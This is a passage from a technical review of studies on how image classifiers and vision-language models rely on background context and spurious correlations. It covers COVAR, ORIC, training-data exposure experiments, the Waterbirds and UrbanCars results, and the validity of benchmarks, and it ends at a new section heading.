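The outlines also count some of the context as foreground. Agarwal and colleagues prompted GroundedSAM to outline the named animal and any "foreground objects", so that a bucket beside an animal would be included. An error caused by the bucket is then classed as foreground-driven, although the bucket is context by the definition used here.

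The paper tests both tools. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures with human outlines, the overlap between GroundedSAM's outlines and the human ones averaged 0.93 out of 1. Erasing the regions that the heat maps ranked highest lowered CLIP's accuracy faster than erasing those chosen by seven or more competing methods. This is good evidence that the maps find regions that matter to CLIP, but not that they find the region that made it change from one name to another.

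### COVAR: the same objects in twenty settings

To build their own benchmark, COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to put every object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a living room. They instructed Emu2 to change only the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the 33,000 edited pictures than on the originals.

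Accuracy hardly changed for the chimpanzee, sea anemone and warplane classes, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that feed in streams).

The heat-map method classified only 15.6% of the errors on the edited pictures as background-driven. The model's accuracy on the edited pictures was 52.2%, so these errors affected about 7.5% of them. Accuracy was 23.8 points lower than on the originals, although only the background was supposed to change. Background-driven errors would account for less than a third of that drop even if the model had made none on the originals.

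Either the editing also made the objects harder to recognise, or the heat maps miss many errors that the background causes, and probably both. Emu2 may have altered the animals despite its instructions, and a comparison with untouched originals can't separate this damage from the effect of context. COVAR allows a fairer comparison because some of its settings are normal for some objects, such as the savanna for zebras and the ocean for great white sharks. Comparing edited zebras in the savanna with edited zebras in a living room would exclude most of the damage from editing.

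Agarwal and colleagues also made the objects smaller by generating more scenery around them, on canvases up to eight times as large. The ViT-B/16's accuracy fell to 25.0%, and background-driven errors rose to 33.9% of all errors, or about 25% of all pictures. In one example, the model recognised an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car once it was smaller. The cow calculation predicts this effect, but CounterAnimal can't show much of it because Wang and colleagues removed the photographs in which the animal was small.

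## Whether broad training data teaches generalisation or makes rare contexts familiar

Choosing rare contexts by counting training images is difficult for models trained on web data, because few combinations of object and context are absent from the web. Suppose one cow photograph in a thousand shows a beach. A training set with 1,300 cows, about the size of one ImageNet class, would contain one or two, while a web collection with two million cows would contain about 2,000. If a model trained on the web collection has a small context gap, it may have learned to recognise cows apart from their surroundings, or it may have been trained on plenty of cows on beaches.

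A benchmark score can't show whether broad training data taught a model to generalise or made the rare contexts familiar. Retraining on FOCUS raised the same problem on a small scale. The model comparisons on STRANGE-Bench and CounterAnimal don't resolve it, because those models differ in much more than the number of rare combinations in their training data.

More data also doesn't necessarily weaken the link between object and context. If 5% of cows stand on sand in both a small and a large collection, sand is equally strong evidence against "cow" in both. Agarwal and colleagues found that "locomotive" and "bullet train" were among CLIP's most frequent answers across all the edited pictures with railway tracks, even when the object had nothing to do with trains. They suggest this reflects how often trains and tracks appear together in CLIP's training data.

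### What deleting the training images would show

The most direct test is to delete every picture of a cow on a beach from the training set, keep the other pictures of cows and of empty beaches, and retrain the model. Its accuracy on cows on beaches should fall sharply if it relied on having such pictures in training, but barely change if it can combine what it learned from separate pictures of cows and beaches. A control model, trained after deleting the same number of random cow pictures, shows how much of the fall comes from having fewer cow pictures.

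Suppose the web model's accuracy on images of cows on beaches is 79% after the random deletion and 60% after the targeted one, while an ImageNet model with similar accuracy on ordinary images scores 50%. Having seen cows on beaches in training would then explain 19 points of the web model's 29-point advantage. The other 10 would come from something else, such as a greater variety of cows in its training data.

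Even this test could overstate the importance of exposure, because once the pictures of cows on beaches are deleted, the remaining beach pictures all show other things, and sand becomes stronger evidence against "cow". In the earlier cow-and-camel calculation, 5% of the cows stood on sand. If none had, even an ideal learner would never answer "cow" for an animal on sand.

### Images matter more than captions

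Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons why CLIP does better than ImageNet models on shifted test sets. These were the size of its training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the wording of the class names at test time, and the training objective of matching images with captions.

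To isolate the effect of captions, one study used the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. At a given accuracy on ordinary test images, the two kinds of model had roughly the same accuracy on shifted images, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

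They then did the reverse with YFCC, the collection of captioned photographs, training a network on the images alone and fine-tuning it on 1.7 million of them, with class names found in the captions as labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Changing the class-name wording or the training rule added no meaningful robustness either. Miller and colleagues' results had already ruled out size as the source of the robustness.

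This comparison is good evidence that the images are the main cause, but it doesn't identify which property of the images matters. YFCC could help because it is more varied, or because it contains pictures like those in the tests. The comparison also uses ImageNet accuracy as its only baseline, and Shi and colleagues later showed that this makes models trained on other data look more robust.

A more recent result on backgrounds fits the same conclusion. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training the same kind of network on the same captioned web images. On ImageNet-9, replacing the original backgrounds with random ones lowered accuracy by 17.2 to 18.7 points for all three. These drops include the damage from cutting and pasting the objects, which probably affects all three networks and would make them look more alike.

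### Deleting close matches, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested exposure by deleting training images. They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M, after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test picture, they used a CLIP model to find the most similar ImageNet training picture, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. The remaining data resembled the test set no more closely than ImageNet does. They trained a new CLIP model for each test set:

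| Test set | Images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would score only about 14% on the sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore concluded that close matches explain little of CLIP's advantage.

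The ObjectNet result is the most relevant to rare contexts, and it shows almost no effect from deleting similar pictures. But this method can leave many pictures with the same combination of object and context. Suppose ImageNet contains one good match for a test photograph of a chair in a bathroom. Every LAION picture of a chair in a bathroom that is slightly less similar to the photograph than that match stays in the training set, and there could be thousands.

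The sketch result turned out to have this weakness. In a follow-up, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used them to train and check classifiers that sorted the rest. At least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier deletions were still sketches, paintings or other renditions. This time they trained one CLIP model on 57 million natural images only and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions:

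| Training set | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing the whole style from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, so exposure matters far more for style than the first study suggested. The same could be true of context, and the small change on ObjectNet doesn't rule it out. The second study can't test this, because its natural images still include objects in all kinds of surroundings.

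Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, held out specific combinations, but of object and style. They trained CLIP models mostly on photographs, varied which other images they added, and tested the models on sketches of held-out classes:

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
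| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes not in that list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3% |

The models could partly combine a known class with a known style, but training on the actual combination still helped. Surprisingly, sketches of other classes made accuracy slightly worse (third row). Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to treat a sketch as evidence for the classes it had seen as sketches. Deleting images of cows on beaches is expected to have the same side effect, because the model would learn to treat sand as evidence for the other classes that appear on it. The sketches in the fourth row came from a different collection, which may account for some of their benefit.

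Other experiments hold out combinations of an object's properties, not pairings of an object with a background. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that training on a wider range of attribute-object combinations helped models with unseen ones, but adding more data of the same kind didn't. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes tests on the 20% of object-property combinations kept out of training. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to test unseen combinations of known concepts. Their network design improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines, which suggests that data isn't the only factor.

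### Counting objects, then pairs

Researchers can also test whether accuracy depends on how often something appears in the training set, without changing that set. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted 4,029 concepts in five large training sets. Each tenfold increase in a concept's count raised CLIP's accuracy on it by roughly the same amount. The trend remained after they deleted the 50 million LAION images most similar to the test sets. This shows that common concepts are easier for CLIP, but the counts don't measure how often a concept appeared in a particular context, such as cows on beaches.

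In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP matches photographs with captions when the objects in them had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP did nearly as well on these combinations as on ones it had seen, and how often the individual objects appeared in training predicted its success. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns objects independently and can recombine them.

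This is the best evidence here for generalisation, but "never all together" is a weak form of novelty. A photograph of a dog, a ball, a bench, a bicycle and a kite could count as new even if every pair of these objects is common. When the researchers searched for captions using images, 89 to 98% of cases counted as new. They also counted an object as present in a training image only if both the caption and an image-tagging program listed it, so a cow on a beach captioned "our cow Daisy" would not count as a beach picture. A match counted as correct if it was among CLIP's top ten, and CLIP could often achieve this by recognising only some of the objects.

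Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, came closer to testing context by studying pairs. They counted words in LAION-400M's captions and calculated pointwise mutual information, which is NPMI before it is scaled to between −1 and 1. They then used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs, each an ImageNet object with a second item, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object.

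Accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of pairs with the highest scores than on the 5% with the lowest. The relative difference was about 30%, so the model still recognised many objects in very unusual pairings. Neither extreme explanation fits well. If CLIP recognised objects independently, the pairing wouldn't affect accuracy, and if it needed to have seen the pair, it would nearly always fail on the rarest ones. Among models trained on the same data, the gap fell only from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

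Qu and Xie also pasted a small generated picture of the second thing onto real ImageNet photographs, and the gap was still 10 points. The object in the photograph was real, so the gap can't be due to that object being badly drawn. However, the pairs at the two extremes may involve different objects, and some objects are harder to recognise whatever is next to them.

Fine-tuning on pasted pictures cut the gap on new pasted pictures to 1 point, but it hardly changed how pair score related to accuracy on the generated scenes. The STRANGE-Bench training experiments had a similar problem.

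### ORIC: objects that don't fit the scene

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a benchmark, Object Recognition in Incongruous Context, that tests whether vision-language models (chat models that accept images) still make context errors despite their broad training. The models must say whether an object is in a photograph, and the scene always suggests the wrong answer. For example, a toy train may be present in an office, or a ball may be missing from a baseball field.

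The questions use 1,000 COCO photographs. To write a question whose answer is yes, the program:

1. ranks the labelled objects in the photograph by the area they cover, and treats the larger half as the context;
2. gives GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and asks whether each smaller object is likely to be there;
3. picks from the objects for which GPT-5 answers no.

To create a question whose answer is no, the program finds the photograph most similar to the original and uses CLIP to score how well that photograph matches the name of each object missing from the original. It then generates questions about the highest-scoring objects. This gives 1,000 questions of each kind. Li and colleagues checked 300 by hand and found errors in 2%.

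They tested 18 models with four wordings of each question and compared the results with those on POPE, an older set of yes-or-no questions whose objects weren't chosen for being out of place. The score is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. Random guessing scores about 50, and always giving the same answer scores 33.3.

| Model | POPE | ORIC | "Yes" answers on ORIC |
|---|---|---|---|
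| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0 | 79.6 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 42% |
| InternVL3-9B | 88.7 | 76.9 | 45% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0 | 74.8 | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 88.1 | 74.4 | 57% |
| Molmo-7B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 69% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 87.6 | 71.6 | 34% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 86.8 | 71.0 | 38% |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5-7B | 83.0 | 69.3 | 34% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 86.2 | 67.8 | 41% |
| Emu3-Chat | 86.7 | 64.8 | 33% |
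| GLM-4v-9B | 83.9 | 62.0 | 23% |
| VILA1.5-13B | 57.5 | 60.4 | 29% |
| EVE-7B-HD | 79.3 | 51.6 | 77% |
| BLIP-3 | 37.3 | 43.0 | 82% |
| Fuyu-8B | 40.5 | 34.2 | 99% |
| Chameleon-7B | 34.0 | 34.1 | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0% |

Every model that does reasonably well on POPE scores 8 to 28 points lower on ORIC. The last three models give nearly the same answer to every question, so their scores don't measure the effect of context. The leading models, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

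Some of the drop comes from smaller objects. Because the program picks from the smaller half, 45% of ORIC's objects are small by Li and colleagues' definition and 14% are large, compared with 28% and 37% in POPE. They report how often four of the models found objects of each size, so we can correct for this difference. Qwen3-VL found about 89% of the objects in POPE and 75% in ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, the model would have found about 86% of its objects. Size therefore explains about 3 of the 14 percentage points for Qwen3-VL, and about 3 of 16 for GPT-5. This supports Li and colleagues' view that size isn't the main cause, although correcting by three broad size groups doesn't account for objects that are partly hidden or blurred.

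They also tried each selection method separately. Compared with randomly chosen objects, GPT-5's selection lowered the share of present objects that Qwen3-VL found from 83% to 74%. CLIP's selection lowered the share of absent objects it correctly rejected from 97% to 84%. The second effect is larger, but the scene may not account for all of it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is about a sheep, but the photograph shows a cow. A model that answers yes may have mistaken the cow for a sheep.

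ORIC doesn't show whether the better models were trained on more of these combinations. It treats a combination as unusual if GPT-5 classifies it as unlikely, and it doesn't use counts from any model's training data.

### Training on 600 questions

Li and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 ORIC-style questions about other COCO photographs. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training favoured those that were correct and in the right format. Its score rose from 79.6 to 82.8 on ORIC and from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, a separate test of objects, attributes and relations. Its score barely changed on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions.

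Most of the improvement was in rejecting absent objects. The share of absent objects the model correctly rejected rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, while the share of present objects it detected rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. The model became less likely to report a ball on a baseball field that had none, but hardly better at detecting a train in an office.

In ORIC, surprising objects are usually present and expected ones are absent, so a model could also improve through a shortcut, by learning to give the opposite of the answer the context suggests. The trained model's improvement on AMBER suggests that it learned something more useful. Li and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Training another copy of the original on 600 ordinary yes-or-no questions would show how much of the gain depends on the unusual scenes.

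### Whether yes-or-no questions measure recognition

A yes-or-no question names the object, so the model only has to check whether it is there, whereas a classifier has to choose the name, often from 1,000 options. The answer to a yes-or-no question also depends on how much evidence the model requires for a yes answer. On ORIC, Janus-Pro found 81.7% of present objects and InternVL3 found 71.6%, but Janus-Pro correctly rejected only 68.8% of absent objects, compared with 82.4% for InternVL3. Janus-Pro's higher score on present objects therefore doesn't establish that it is better at recognising objects in odd places.

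Psychologists separate these two things with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of present objects found) + z(share of absent objects rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. This gives 1.39 for Janus-Pro and 1.50 for InternVL3. The two models are about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, but Janus-Pro answers yes more readily.

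Context can shift this threshold too. Qu and Xie tested a version of LLaVA, which is built on CLIP, on questions about photographs. Accuracy differed by 15 points between the most and least common word pairs on open questions, but by only 4 points on yes-or-no questions. LLaVA was also more likely to say yes when the things in the question often appear together. This raises accuracy when the correct answer is yes and presumably lowers it when the answer is no, so the effects partly cancel in the average. ORIC avoids this cancellation by asking about unlikely objects that are present and likely objects that are absent. A yes-or-no test that doesn't select objects this way could greatly understate the influence of context.

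Tests that ask a model to name an object can also mislead, because the choice of wrong options affects how much the scene helps. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two chat models to choose an object's name from eight options, once with the scene visible and once with everything but the object painted grey. Removing the scene raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL3.5's from 91% to 76%. The seven wrong options were objects typical of other kinds of scene, so when the scene was a kitchen, for example, a model could often find the right answer just by picking the object that belongs in a kitchen. If the wrong options had been other kitchen objects, the scene would have helped much less.

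Researchers could use ORIC's photographs to compare the two formats directly. They could draw a box around each out-of-place object, ask the same models to name it, and check whether the models fail on the same objects they overlook in the yes-or-no test.

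## Whether benchmarks agree on which models and methods are robust

Pasting objects into training pictures closed the context gap on STRANGE-Bench's generated scenes, but most of the gap remained on photographs. The benchmarks may therefore not measure a single ability. If they do, they should rank training methods in roughly the same order.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked whether benchmarks agree on which methods are robust, using published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. The scores came from SubpopBench, a software library that runs the same methods on many datasets. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, the collection of photographs sorted by object and context. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

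### What the methods know about the groups

Four kinds of training matter most for these rankings:

- Ordinary training lowers the average error over all training pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly count.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.
- Balancing makes every group count equally, by showing rare groups more often (resampling), multiplying their loss (reweighting) or discarding pictures from the large groups.
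- Last-layer retraining, or DFR, trains a network normally, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on balanced groups.

All but ordinary training need a group label for each picture they balance or weight, such as "waterbird on land". Bell and colleagues tested the methods on a ResNet50. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, provide scores for ordinary training and last-layer retraining on a CLIP network:

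| Method | Network | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, last layer only | CLIP | no | 61.6% |
| Ordinary training, whole network | CLIP | no | 72.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | CLIP | yes | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | ResNet50 | yes | 84.8% |
| Resampling | ResNet50 | yes | 85.6% |
| Reweighting | ResNet50 | yes | 86.7% |

Last-layer retraining can't be compared with the other three group methods because the two networks differ too much. Those three score within two points of each other, so the choice between them matters much less than having group labels.

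Researchers also use group labels to choose a model. For each method, Bell and colleagues tried 16 random settings, kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and trained with it three times. Even ordinary training benefits from group labels in a comparison like this. A developer without them would have to choose by average accuracy, which can be high even when accuracy on the worst group is low.

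### Three requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements.

"ERM failure" requires ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), to do worse on some groups than on others. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation across groups of the accuracy of a network trained this way. "Discriminative power" requires different methods to get different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

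"Convergent validity" means that a benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones. To define similarity, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once normally and once with each picture weighted by the inverse of its group's size. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 60 times as much as a landbird on land. They compare the two models on the worst group:

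K = log [ P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model) ]

A high K means that the ordinary model fails on these pictures largely because it follows the spurious correlation. If the probabilities are averages per picture, which seems likely because the published values are small, Waterbirds' K of 1.32 means that the reweighted model gives the correct label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary model does.

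K has an advantage over measures such as mutual information, which only count how often object and context occur together, because it also responds to noise in either one. When Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds, K rose if they strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the bird, and fell if they added noise to the background. The cow calculation gives the same pattern.

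For each pair of benchmarks, they then calculated the correlation between the methods' scores and plotted it against the difference in K. Convergent validity is the rate at which this correlation falls as the difference grows. Waterbirds has a convergent validity of 0.41, so its correlation with another benchmark falls by about that much for each additional unit of difference in K.

### Which benchmarks fail

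Bell and colleagues used existing benchmarks and made two of their own as checks. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and the region is so hard to tell from the image that a classifier can't use it as a shortcut.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
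| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour, linked to gender) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST (digits, linked to colour) | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
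| ImageNetBG (from ImageNet-9) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

They conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. They don't state a cut-off for any requirement, and they treat MetaShift as valid even though it separates the methods no better than Animals vs. Plants does.

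The finding on ImageNetBG doesn't extend to the ImageNet-9 comparisons described earlier. SubpopBench has no background labels for these images, so its groups are just the nine classes. The small spread shows that models trained the ordinary way are about equally accurate on every class. It doesn't show how much they rely on the background, which is what the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand measures.

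Animals vs. Plants has no shortcut to exploit, yet Bell and colleagues count it as meeting the first two requirements. Groups can evidently differ in accuracy for other reasons, such as one class having fewer training pictures. Only convergent validity is left to detect the problem, and its highest scores come partly from benchmarks sharing the same design. Citybirds has the same birds, group sizes and K as Waterbirds, so the two were almost certain to agree.

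NICO++, with a K of −0.47, is the least like Waterbirds. On NICO++, reweighting made the network worse on its weakest group. *NICO++* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, compares it with eight others and finds that it has the largest change in what the pictures look like and the smallest change in how pictures relate to labels. A method designed to break the link between object and background therefore has little to correct on NICO++, which could explain why success on Waterbirds doesn't carry over.

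Noise may also contribute. Three methods' worst-group accuracies on NICO++ are 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45. Averaging three training runs on a worst group of 15 pictures would give such scores, and each method would then differ from the next by one correct answer in 45. Larger groups could produce the same percentages, but a ranking based on such small margins could easily change with new test pictures.

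A theoretical paper, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), offers a related explanation for why benchmarks favour different methods. It argues that methods using group labels suit datasets such as Waterbirds, where the misleading cue is simple and changes a lot, but may have less of an advantage when the shift is subtle and involves many features. The amount of training data also matters. On Coloured MNIST, ordinary training with 500 pictures scored 13 points below a model given grey digits, which couldn't use colour. The gap fell to 3 points with 2,000 pictures, leaving much less room for any method to improve.

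### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K on their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that performs best on it. They tested this advice on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem, and compared it with always using the method with the best average score. That method was group DRO when they averaged over all benchmarks and resampling when they averaged over only the valid ones.

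Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight datasets. But the published scores for this strategy average 71.8% over the eight, compared with 72.3% for always resampling and 71.5% for always using group DRO. The strategy fell behind resampling mainly because of MetaShift, where using the closest benchmark, Coloured MNIST, led to a method that scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling. Without MetaShift, the strategy would have had the best average, by about half a point.

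The recipe is sensible, but there is little evidence for it, and resampling seems at least as good a default. K also requires group labels, and someone who has them could instead compare the worst-group accuracy of a few methods on the real problem. That takes more computing but doesn't depend on having a benchmark that resembles the problem.

### When fixing one shortcut exposes another

Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut, but a photograph may contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to test two at once. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a street or country scene, beside a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

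In the training set, the background matches the car type in 95% of pictures, and the object independently does so at the same rate. Neither matches in only 0.25% of pictures. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 training pictures per class, so this amounts to ten pictures of each car type. The test set has 500 pictures, divided equally among the eight combinations of car type, background and object.

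Li and colleagues measure three gaps, each from the average accuracy weighted by the training frequencies:

| Method | Group labels used | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
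| Discarding pictures | both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Discarding pictures | background only | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Discarding pictures | object only | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | background only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | object only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When a method used labels for only one shortcut, the gap for the other grew. Li and colleagues conclude that reducing the network's reliance on one shortcut increases its reliance on the other. The labels in the table were also used to select models, including for ordinary training, which did not otherwise use them.

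The gaps can also grow even if the classifier doesn't rely more on the background or the object. Suppose the car's appearance favours the right type by 10 to 1, while the background and the object each change the odds by a factor of 19, as a 95% link implies. If only the object is unusual, the background cancels it out (10 × 19 ÷ 19 = 10), and the classifier is right. If both are unusual, the odds fall to 10 to 361, and the classifier is wrong. This fits the ordinary network's two small gaps and one huge one.

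Suppose training makes the network ignore the background but leaves the object's weight unchanged. An unusual object then outweighs the car (10 ÷ 19), because the background no longer corrects the error. The gap for unusual objects should grow until it equals the gap for unusual objects and backgrounds together, while the latter stays the same. Li and colleagues got close to this result when they balanced the backgrounds by discarding pictures, with gaps of 36.4 and 35.8 points. Balancing the objects gave gaps of 60.2 and 62.4 points. Testing the ordinary network on cars with a blank background and an unusual object would show how much weight it already gave the object.

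The extra errors matter to someone using the classifier, whatever their cause. But here too, a network with a smaller gap can make more errors. Discarding pictures until all eight groups are the same size leaves about 80 for training, and average accuracy drops to 71.1%. The network trained on them has almost no gap for unusual objects, but it classifies only about 71% of those pictures correctly, compared with 86% for the ordinary network.

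Methods that guess the groups have trouble when there are two shortcuts, in this case the background and an object. One such method, JTT ("Just Train Twice"), trains a network briefly and then gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were around 71%. JTT based on the first pass left gaps of 8.1 points for backgrounds and 13.3 for objects, while JTT based on the second left gaps of 23.3 and 5.3. A developer who knew about only one shortcut could choose the version with the smaller gap for that shortcut and miss the larger gap for the other.

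Li and colleagues' method trains separate last layers on pictures with swapped backgrounds and pictures with swapped objects, then combines their predictions. It reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with average accuracy of 96.7%. It needs no group labels, but the developer must know both shortcuts in advance and be able to edit them. Rubinstein and colleagues reached 100% on UrbanCars by cutting out the car before classification, provided the program picked the right cut-out.

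The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark, and adding a similar one to the validation pictures raised an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. With training on altered backgrounds, the gain was 36 points, which Li and colleagues count as a stronger reliance on watermarks. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 6-point difference amounts to three pictures.

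### Benchmarks on which better models are always better

A benchmark might also fail to test for spurious correlations. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) define a spurious correlation as harmful if using it raises accuracy on ordinary data but lowers accuracy on shifted data. If models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, using every available cue seems to have done no harm. They call a benchmark with this pattern misspecified because it can't show whether a method removes harmful correlations.

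They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that the rising line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an abstract making the same argument, describes one condition. In the shifted data, the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise.

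In the cow example, weakening the link between animal and landscape can be enough to penalize reliance on context. The animal's appearance gives odds of 10 to 1, so classifying by the animal alone is 91% accurate. Classifying by the landscape alone is 95% accurate in training, because 95% of training pictures have the usual landscape. If 93% of test pictures have the usual landscape, classifying by landscape is still more accurate than classifying by the animal, and the benchmark rewards reliance on context. If only 80% do, classifying by landscape is 11 points less accurate, even though grass is still evidence for "cow".

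Salaudeen and colleagues examined datasets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still had a rising line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes their advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and to avoid averaging over datasets. Its example is a classifier for collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of this condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a classifier that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients.

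How the tested models differ also affects whether a line appears. Suppose two models classify by the landscape whenever they can't recognize the animal, and one recognizes 60% of animals while the other recognizes 80%. On ordinary pictures, 95% of which have the usual landscape, they score about 98% and 99%. On cows on sand, they score about 60% and 80%. The second model scores higher on both tests, but every error either model makes on sand comes from relying on the landscape. A rising line across models like these would mean only that they differ more in how well they recognize the animal than in how they use context.

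Sanyal and colleagues showed that wrong training labels can produce a falling trend. On Coloured MNIST, however, they found that the trend still rose if training stopped before the networks had memorised those labels. The same test could therefore look well specified or misspecified depending on when training stopped.

When models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better on a benchmark's shifted test set, that is still a good reason to doubt that the benchmark can rank methods for removing spurious correlations. It is much weaker evidence that the benchmark contains no harmful spurious correlations. In their later search for hidden failures, Salaudeen and colleagues found that the images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set.

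### Over 90% on Waterbirds without any rare examples

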